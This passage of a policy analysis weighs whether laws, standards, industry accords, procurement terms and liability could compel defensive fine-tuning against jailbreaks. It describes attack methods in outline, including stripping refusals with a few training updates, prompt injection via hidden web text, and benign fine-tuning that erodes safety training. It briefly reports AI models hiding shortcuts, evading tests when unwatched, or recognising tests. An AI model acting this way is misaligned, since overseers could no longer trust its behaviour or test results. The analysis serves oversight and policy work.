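The AI Act has a separate result requirement for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that decides university admissions. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidents and errors, and treats deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. On this reading, a company's duty to resist jailbreaks is mainly in the cybersecurity paragraph, 15(5).

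The difference matters because one paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, while the other requires it only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers set a lower standard for attacks because a provider has less control over what outsiders do. They also argue that "appropriate" cannot mean complete protection, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so it can rise over time.

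This flexibility is sensible, but it gives companies little guidance on what they must achieve. A provider could also choose the measure that makes its system look most robust. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write detailed standards by April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The standards were late, which was one of the main reasons lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A result requirement is hard to apply without an agreed test, and robustness to jailbreaks is harder to measure than most product safety.

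Systems on the market before the deadline do not have to meet Article 15 unless their design later changes significantly, so some companies may hurry to release theirs in time.

It is unclear whether a provider could meet Article 15 with a filter while leaving the model itself weak. Nolte and colleagues think each component needs its own assessment, with the results then combined to judge the whole system. On that reading, a good filter would not entirely make up for a model that breaks easily. But Article 15 allows a range of technical solutions "where appropriate", so a provider could argue that further training is unnecessary when the filter already works.

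### A result requirement that already applies

On 2 December 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the provider has adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct reported misuse.

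This is closer to the proposal than Article 55 because it isn't limited to the largest models and makes adequate protection a condition of sale. The European Union's explanatory text lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, alongside data cleaning, filters and abuse detection. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers might meet this standard mainly with filters.

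For open-weight models, much depends on how a court interprets the word "significant". Qi and colleagues removed most of a Llama model's refusals with six training updates. A court might consider a similar change to an image generator insignificant because it takes so little work, or significant because it alters the weights. If the court considered it insignificant, developers of open-weight image generators would need safeguards that survive retraining, or would have to keep the relevant material out of the training data. If the court considered it significant, ordinary refusal training might be enough.

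The ban also has a narrow target. Examiners can agree fairly easily on whether an image shows a recognisable person naked, but would find it much harder to agree on whether an answer about chemistry gives meaningful help to a poisoner. The ban is therefore evidence that lawmakers can write a result requirement for a well-defined harm, but weaker evidence that they can write one for jailbreaks in general.

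### A European security standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in December 2025. The standard sets out requirements for companies that develop or operate AI. Following it is voluntary, but companies that claim to do so must meet every provision containing "shall". Provisions containing "should" are recommendations.

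Under ETSI's provisions, developers and operators "shall" make sure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and cope with unexpected inputs and breakdowns. This requires a result but sets no numerical threshold. No current language model meets the requirement if it is read literally, but other provisions show that ETSI didn't mean it that way. They state that some risk will remain after a company has applied its controls, and they require developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve.

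The standard requires ("shall") developers to ensure that every model they release has been through "a security assessment process", and operators to test a system before they deploy it. It recommends ("should") that both use independent testers. It also recommends that, after a major update, developers proceed "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test again. A company could therefore follow the standard without retesting an updated model, even though later training can undo earlier safety training.

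No provision in ETSI's standard mentions adversarial training. The standard refers readers to a separate guide for examples of how to implement the standard, but companies can conform without following the guide, so any recommendation of adversarial training there would be advice. The same is true of the implementation guide to the UK government's AI security code, since the code itself is voluntary.

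### China's pass marks

China has the most detailed result requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration and testing of services that could influence public opinion, so companies that need to register have a strong reason to meet it.

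Before an assessment, the provider builds banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. These are the minimum sizes and pass marks in the appendix on assessment:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers safe in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
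| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusing legitimate questions is a strength. A rule that sets only a minimum refusal rate encourages developers to make models refuse too often, and neither the EU's rules nor ETSI's standard sets a numerical limit on refusing legitimate questions. The pharmacy supplier's Candidate 2 would fail because it refused 20% of harmless questions.

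Candidate 1 would probably pass, even though it stated the fatal dose to 60% of customers who mentioned a pharmacology exam. The standard calls for test questions that could draw out unsafe answers, but it doesn't require testers to disguise them, try repeatedly or adapt to a refusal. Providers must monitor inputs for injection and other attacks, but this is a system-level safeguard. The pass marks therefore measure ordinary refusal training more than resistance to jailbreaks.

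Averaging can also hide failures on a single type of risk. The standard lists 31 types, including endangering someone's physical or mental health. The content bank needs only 20 questions on that type. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives dangerous answers to all 20 and safe answers to the other 1,980. In a sample of 1,000 questions, about 10 answers would be unsafe, and the standard allows 100. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because its bank has to cover only 17 of the 31 types, and endangering health isn't one of them.

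### Retraining and censorship in the Chinese standard

The Chinese standard requires a provider to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of the model's quality during development. The provider "may" do this by fine-tuning on safety data, for example. An assessor then looks for records of whatever safety measures the provider took.

The wording is stronger for models already launched. A provider that finds safety problems in service must deal with them promptly, and "shall" also optimise the model using "targeted fine-tuning", reinforcement learning and "other methods". This is very close to requiring defensive fine-tuning, though after release. The words "other methods" leave some room for alternatives, but a provider would have trouble arguing that a filter optimises the model.

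The pass marks also give providers a reason to train their models. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a filter that blocks unsafe answers afterwards shouldn't improve the score for safe content. Providers could use other methods, such as cleaning the pretraining data, but fine-tuning is the obvious way to raise a low score.

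Much of what the standard tests is political. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The refusal test focuses on this group and on discrimination. Each of these types of risk needs at least 50 questions in the content bank, compared with 20 for types such as invasion of privacy. The questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, so a provider can't pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

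Some of the aims, such as protecting privacy and preventing discrimination, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. The testing methods would work equally well for any list of forbidden content. The proposal doesn't define the "safety behaviour" that companies must make harder to break, so a government could use the same requirement to make political censorship harder to get around. A democratic legislature should therefore write the list of harms into the law and keep it short.

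Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which provided the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how quickly they update their models. The standard is good evidence that a regulator can write numerical thresholds for language models, but much weaker evidence that the thresholds make those models safer.

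### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a process requirement. It applies most heavily to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require defensive fine-tuning or a particular attack success rate.

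It can still make a company's own promises binding. If a developer's framework commits it to adversarial fine-tuning before every release, skipping that training could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, or it can promise less in the first place.

New York's RAISE Act began with a result requirement. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments moved the act from banning dangerous releases towards requiring companies to explain how they manage the danger. It takes effect in January 2027.

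### Whether any rule makes the training compulsory

| Rule | Main kind | Testing before release | Defensive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Process | Required, under attack | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Process, plus a result that each company defines | Required, under attack | Optional |
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Result | Needed in practice to show resilience | Not mentioned |
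| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Result | Needed in practice to show that safeguards work | Optional |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Result without a number, plus process | Required | Not mentioned |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Result, plus process | Required, mostly with direct questions | Optional before release, expected after faults in service |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Process | Developers must report their risk assessments | Not mentioned |

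None of these rules requires defensive fine-tuning before release. Most call for some kind of testing, so the proposal would extend existing law on testing and add a new requirement for training.

Requiring a result can still make training unavoidable in practice, depending mostly on what the examiner tests. If the examiner attacks the whole service, the developer can choose between training and filters, and will often prefer a filter because it is quicker to fix. If the examiner tests the model's direct output, as in China, filters don't help the developer pass. Filters are also of little use with open-weight models.

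The protections a developer needs also depend on how strict the threshold is. Ordinary refusal training might be enough to reach 90%, whereas a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks would probably require both adversarial fine-tuning and filters. Regulators who want developers to train their models can therefore largely achieve this by setting a demanding threshold that the model must meet without filters. Developers could then no longer choose the cheapest protection, but regulators would have some assurance that the model resists jailbreaks when a filter fails.

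### Three sample clauses

These clauses show what each kind of rule might look like for defensive fine-tuning:

- **Method:** Before release, the developer must fine-tune the model on at least 10,000 successful attacks against it, each paired with a safe response.
- **Result:** Before release, an independent examiner must attack the model in the form in which the developer will supply it, using unpublished requests and up to ten attempts at each. No type of attack may succeed on more than 5% of requests, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests.
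- **Process:** Before release, the developer must identify who might attack the model and what harm could follow, test it against those attacks, and record why its safeguards are sufficient. A developer that hasn't used defensive fine-tuning must explain why. The regulator may reject the explanation and stop the release.

For closed models such as GPT or Claude, which the developer runs on its own computers, the method clause would change little at companies that already do this training on a large scale. A reluctant company could comply by finding one jailbreak that works and rewording it 10,000 times. Perversely, the clause would also be harder to meet for models that are harder to break, because 10,000 successful attacks would be harder to find. If the drafters dropped the word "successful", a company could train on attacks that had never worked.

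The result clause would allow the developer to use filters and account limits, since the examiner would attack the service as customers receive it. But 5% is much stricter than it looks. Gemini 4 Argon did well in the Gray Swan tracker, but if its 2.3% rate applied to each of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.023)^{10}\approx 21\%.$$

A model would stay below 5% after ten independent attempts only if each attempt had about a 0.5% chance of success or less. A legislator who saw the 2.3% figure and wrote a 5% limit into law might accidentally ban every model on the market. The regulator would have to run the test on existing models before setting the limit.

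The process clause suits closed models fairly well. Their developers know a lot about attacks on their own systems and already produce much of the necessary documentation for the EU. The clause would also let a company use a filter instead of defensive fine-tuning where the filter works better. But it works only if the regulator can spot a bad explanation.

All three clauses are harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer could fully satisfy the method clause, and someone could still remove the protection the same afternoon. Whoever writes the result clause must also decide whether the examiner may retrain the model before attacking it. If retraining isn't allowed, the test won't cover the most obvious way to misuse the model. If it is allowed, current defences may well fail. Even with AntiDote, 9.8% of Gemma-3-27B's answers were harmful after fairly mild retraining. A 5% limit could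 therefore amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models.

Lawmakers might want such a ban for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they should decide on it openly, not through the wording of a test. The ban would make no sense for a small model with no dangerous knowledge. The process clause handles this difference best because the developer has to start with the harm that could follow. If little harm could follow, the developer can justify releasing a model whose refusals are easy to remove.

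The last case is the assistant that the pharmacy fine-tuned for its own customers. In the EU, a company that adapts a model generally takes on a provider's duties once the adaptation uses a third of the original training compute, and the pharmacy's would use far less. The proposal, however, would cover the new weights. Its method clause would require the pharmacy to collect 10,000 attacks for a chatbot that has perhaps two kinds of dangerous information, fatal doses and customers' order histories. It might be safer, and much cheaper, to give the assistant no access to order histories and have a pharmacist approve its answers about doses.

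Under the result clause, the pharmacy would get credit for those precautions if the examiner tested for the harms the assistant could actually cause. If the examiner used a general set of questions, the pharmacy might fail because its assistant could be persuaded to write an insulting poem. The process clause would require the pharmacy to write only a few pages, but many shops would probably copy them from a template. A regulator could reduce this copying by running a short attack on a sample of assistants.

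The process clause is the best starting point for all three models, but it doesn't make Premise 3 true by itself, because a company can complete every step and still release a weak model. Adding a modest result requirement for models that their developers run themselves would help, particularly if the regulator had tried out the test beforehand and kept the questions secret. The combination would keep the weakest models off the market and give other developers a reason to improve, but it would do much less for open-weight models. The method clause, which is closest to the proposal as worded, is the weakest option, because a company can comply fully and still leave its model about as easy to break as before.

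## How industry practice could become a requirement

Premise 4 is that developers would not do enough unprompted. No company can prevent every jailbreak, so "enough" has to mean the training and testing whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, counting everyone affected. A law would add little except paperwork if companies already do that much. Even if they don't, pressure from governments, customers, insurers or courts might lead them to do it without a statute that names defensive fine-tuning.

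### What developers already do

The leading developers of closed models adopted safety measures before any law required them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Google was training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks by 2025, and OpenAI has used GPT-Red or a predecessor on every production model since GPT-5.3. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have also let a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. CAISI reported more than 40 assessments.

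These companies disclose more about testing than about training. OpenAI publishes jailbreak results and describes its training in outline, Google has explained its method for Gemini 2.5 in detail, and Anthropic has published much less about how it trains. They also rely on training to different extents. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, Anthropic credits its policy with speeding up work on classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs. The proposal would not accept these filters as a substitute for training.

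Practice among open-weight developers varies more. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a hostile downloader could achieve. But in the Gray Swan tracker, most attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi model and nearly all against Nvidia's Nemotron, while Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost all of them. The tracker measures only how well models resist attacks, so Moonshot or Nvidia may have tried defensive fine-tuning and done it badly. Either way, some developers are clearly still behind the industry's leaders.

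The laggards also have many users. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Roughly 40% of new adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

Voluntary policies are also easy to change. The changelog of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions, five of them from February to July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but customers can't count on this year's promise next year. Companies may also fail to keep a promise they haven't changed. In *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the openness about testing that it had promised at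 the Seoul AI summit in 2024. PauseAI wants AI development to stop, so it is not a neutral judge. Even if it was right, the Seoul pledge carried no penalty for breaking it.

### Why a company might stop short

Suppose an incident would cost the victims $10 million, and the pharmacy's supplier could cut the yearly chance of one from 5% to 2% by spending $200,000 on defensive fine-tuning. Expected harm would fall by 0.03 × $10 million, or $300,000, so the training would be worth doing. But if the supplier had to pay only a third of the victims' losses, it would spend $200,000 to save $100,000. If the training also delayed release by a month and a rival released first, the supplier would lose sales as well.

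Customers can change this calculation by choosing models that resist prompt injection. The pharmacy might choose one because it doesn't want a hidden line on a web page to make the model send order histories to a stranger. If this brought the supplier another $150,000 in profit, that would cover the cost of the training.

This works best when the buyer suffers from the failure. The pharmacy has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the victims would be strangers. Market pressure is therefore probably strongest against prompt injection and weakest against the jailbreaks that could do the most damage. A well-known company would still fear bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. But many buyers seem to care more about price and convenience, even when a failure would hurt them. National Law Review says Chinese models are appealing because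 they are cheaper, downloadable and beyond the reach of an American shutdown order.

### A joint promise: the White House Accord

When rivals all promise the same precautions, each has less reason to fear that the others will skip them and release first. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). National Law Review describes its four layers:

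1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

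The Accord does not specify a technical test, set qualifications for auditors or require publication of their findings. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. An auditor could check that a company's monitoring runs as described without attempting a jailbreak. None of the four layers calls for defensive fine-tuning.

The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. CNA's *US administration officials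 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the Medicare breach better than it describes a jailbreak.

Each company will write its own minimum standards, so Nvidia could meet every deadline and still leave Nemotron as easy to break as it is now. The audits may vary just as much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave a gap by not defining who counts as independent.

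A promise like this can become binding in two ways. The first is through consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a company that misleads customers about its practices. (The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force.) But it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is vague.

The other way is for lawmakers to copy the promise into a statute, which the Accord says may make sense "over time". This has already happened in some states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. OpenAI's June blueprint, described in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Companies'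 voluntary practices could therefore become the national minimum, and companies that expect this have a reason to keep their promises modest.

Congress has moved slowly, however. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, and three years later there was still no federal AI statute. The law firm also sees an antitrust risk in the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

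### Government access before release

A government can also make a practice compulsory by controlling when models come out. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2 June 2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

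Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw them. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the letter, and officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for judging the model too dangerous. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

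OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing because the executive branch now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main products for 19 days will treat a request as an order. The framework was still secret by October, and Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI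 Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, took the opposite view of the order's legal force, arguing that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without a statute and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may well be right about the law, but a court can only rule if somebody sues. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the laboratories probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner's description better fits the events of June and July, though the evidence covers only two companies over two months.

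If Transformer's account is correct, a single jailbreak led to a leading model being taken off the market, which gives every large developer a strong reason to make its models harder to break. But developers can't train towards a standard they haven't seen, and the only benchmark in the order measures how well a model can hack, not how well its refusals withstand jailbreaks. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret, as export rules have long done for encryption and computer hardware.

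### Terms of purchase

Governments also buy AI, and they can set conditions on what they buy without a licensing law. Tillipman describes how a preference can become a requirement. An agency first gives higher scores to bidders whose models have been through government testing, and later rejects bidders whose models haven't. FedRAMP, the US scheme for checking the security of cloud services, started as guidance to agencies. It soon became, in practice, a condition of selling to them, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

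AI companies already face similar purchase terms on a different subject. The Department of Energy requires contractors to follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles" and can end their contracts if they don't. This contract clause also applies to subcontractors at every level.

The same mechanism could affect a company that never deals with the government. Suppose the pharmacy chain fills prescriptions under a federal health contract, and the contract requires any chatbot that patients use to pass a prompt injection test. The pharmacy would require its model supplier to meet that condition, and the supplier would probably improve the model for all its customers because maintaining two versions costs more. Tillipman thinks federal accessibility rules spread through the software market in a similar way.

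Purchase terms could therefore reach weaker suppliers that the Accord does not cover, including open-weight developers if a contractor uses their models. They would not stop someone from downloading a model to misuse it. They also depend on a test that agencies trust, and Tillipman objects that the current one relies on a classified threshold at the NSA. She proposes that CAISI publish common methods and that accredited outsiders run the tests, with secret threat details kept in a restricted annex. She says officials have done the opposite for now, telling CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments.

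### Insurers and courts

An insurer that would have to pay for a failure can refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless the customer takes precautions. Cyber insurers commonly require their customers' staff to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. Insurers could treat robustness testing the same way.

Some of the institutions this would need already exist. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines an audit of a company's security controls with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, which involves technical testing of agents, with new tests every quarter. Quarterly retesting suits a danger that changes as attackers adapt, and it goes beyond the proposal, which requires a new test only when the weights change. But an insurer cares about losses that its customer would have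 to pay. If the victims of a jailbreak can't recover money from the developer, its insurer has little reason to demand better training.

Whether victims can recover money depends largely on how courts define reasonable care. Common practice counts as evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In the classic American case, two tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs, but an appeals court held the owner liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

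The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L,$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. For the pharmacy's supplier, B is $200,000 and P × L is 0.03 × $10 million, or $300,000, so leaving out the training would be careless. The supplier's own calculation pointed the other way because it expected to pay only a third of the loss. Liability for the full amount would remove the conflict. Courts use the formula as a guide, since they rarely have such neat figures.

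In AI, this reasoning would most hurt developers that lag behind industry practice. A victim's lawyer could show that OpenAI and Google train their models on attacks and ask why the defendant didn't. The defendant might answer that many companies rely on filters instead. The victim would also have to show that the training would probably have stopped the attack, and developers' before-and-after figures are poor evidence of that. The person who wrote the jailbreak is also partly to blame, and a court may hold only that person responsible.

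### Designs for a binding rule

Several heads of AI companies have asked for something firmer than the Accord. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals to existing bodies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an equivalent of FINRA, the body that American brokers fund to police themselves under government supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

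| Design | Who examines the model | Who could stop a release | Testing, training or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | Only the company | Neither by name: audits of controls |
| June executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, on the order's own terms | Testing of hacking ability |
| Amodei's essay | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government | Testing |
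| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge | Testing |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | Testing |

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency rules were right while the risks were vague but are no longer enough. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the proposal in more detail and limits the duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Evaluators would publish their own reviews, and the government could assign evaluators at random so that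 companies can't choose a lenient one.

The framework doesn't name a training technique, but it would put some pressure on developers to use one. Regulators could act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". To judge how much risk remains, an evaluator has to find out whether the safeguards hold under attack. A company with a closed model could satisfy the evaluator with good filters, but the developer of a capable open-weight model would have to show that the protection in the weights survives retraining or that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

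The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn would let the government block a model only if serious harm was foreseeable and imminent, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Serious harm means damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the verdict.

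These thresholds exclude most of the harm that jailbreaks and prompt injection cause today. The pharmacy's assistant could reveal fatal doses to one customer after another without coming near them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. A high threshold makes sense for a power as drastic as withdrawing a product, but it leaves ordinary harm to other laws. Under the framework, compliance would not protect a company from liability under state law, but the draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

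Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act also provides for independent evaluation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its emergency power has a similar threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars, so the threshold can't be what makes the first bill weaker. The same commentary warns that if companies must report every escape from a test environment, they can reduce the number of reports by training models not to try, or to try only when nobody is watching. This worry is plausible because Google has already seen a model learn to hide its shortcuts.

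Other critics suspect Anthropic's motive. When Amodei published the essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge, because they exempt almost all of Anthropic's smaller competitors.

Hassabis proposes a gentler start in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Laboratories would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, models would have to pass it before companies could sell them in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists cyber, biological and deceptive abilities as the things to test. Like Amodei's four dangers, these are mostly about what a model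 can do, so a robustness test would have to be added to support a defensive fine-tuning requirement.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) calls the proposal politically astute, since an administration that dislikes licensing could accept an arm's-length body funded by the laboratories. But a body that depends on a few large companies for its budget and expertise may treat them leniently. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, welcomes the plan but insists on independent experts and transparency. A reader commented on the article that companies would train their models to recognise a published test, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests. Keeping the questions secret and publishing the pass mark would largely answer that objection, though a model may recognise a test it has never seen.

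Some people in the industry consider even voluntary review too heavy. Tillipman writes that phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the first signing ceremony for the June order. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. The version Trump signed cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Smaller laboratories are unhappy that the framework is private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), and a secret rule does favour companies that were present when officials discussed it.

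### Where the fourth premise holds

Premise 4 is mostly false about defensive fine-tuning itself at a handful of leading closed developers. OpenAI and Google clearly do it without a law that mentions it, and Anthropic has trained Claude against prompt injection. It is harder to tell whether these companies do enough against catastrophic misuse, because customers put the least pressure on them there and outsiders can see little of that work.

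The premise is much more plausible for the rest of the industry. Gemini 4 Argon's result in the Gray Swan tracker shows that strong resistance to jailbreaks is achievable, but widely used models fell far short of it. The Accord and the pre-release reviews put pressure mainly on the companies that already do the most. Purchase terms and liability could reach the others, but they have not yet been used consistently against jailbreaks. A requirement would therefore most affect the developers that are furthest behind, many of which publish their models' weights or operate outside the United States.

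## Which company in the supply chain should carry the duty

Premise 5 is that lawmakers can place the duty on companies able to meet it. The proposal applies to anyone who releases a model with changed weights, so a pharmacy chain that adapts a model for its website would have the same duties as Google. Lawmakers could instead put the whole duty on the base developer, which usually has far more skill and money. But the pharmacy's changes to the model may undo the base developer's safety training.

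### How harmless training weakens a model

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples from public sets of everyday instructions. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with none of the harmful test requests. Picking the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training, judged by the direction in which each example pushed the weights, did less damage than picking at random, but harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time. A downstream developer therefore can't rely on careful data selection to preserve a model's safety training. The experiments updated every weight in the model, and methods that train only a small add-on may do less damage.

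*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues described one of them, shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Safety behaviour also seems to depend on a small share of the weights, which ordinary training can overwrite. And because pretraining used much more data than safety training, further fine-tuning can quickly move a model back towards its earlier behaviour.

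*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that process sound, and *SPQR* (2025) found it in image generators. In many of the *SPQR* tests, harmful output returned after fine-tuning, even though the generators followed prompts and produced good images as well as before, or better. A company that checked only quality would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded. The pharmacy could easily make this mistake. If it fine-tunes its assistant on old customer questions, its staff will check whether the answers about stock and opening hours have improved, but they may not think to repeat the question about a fatal dose.

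### What happens when a rule covers only one company

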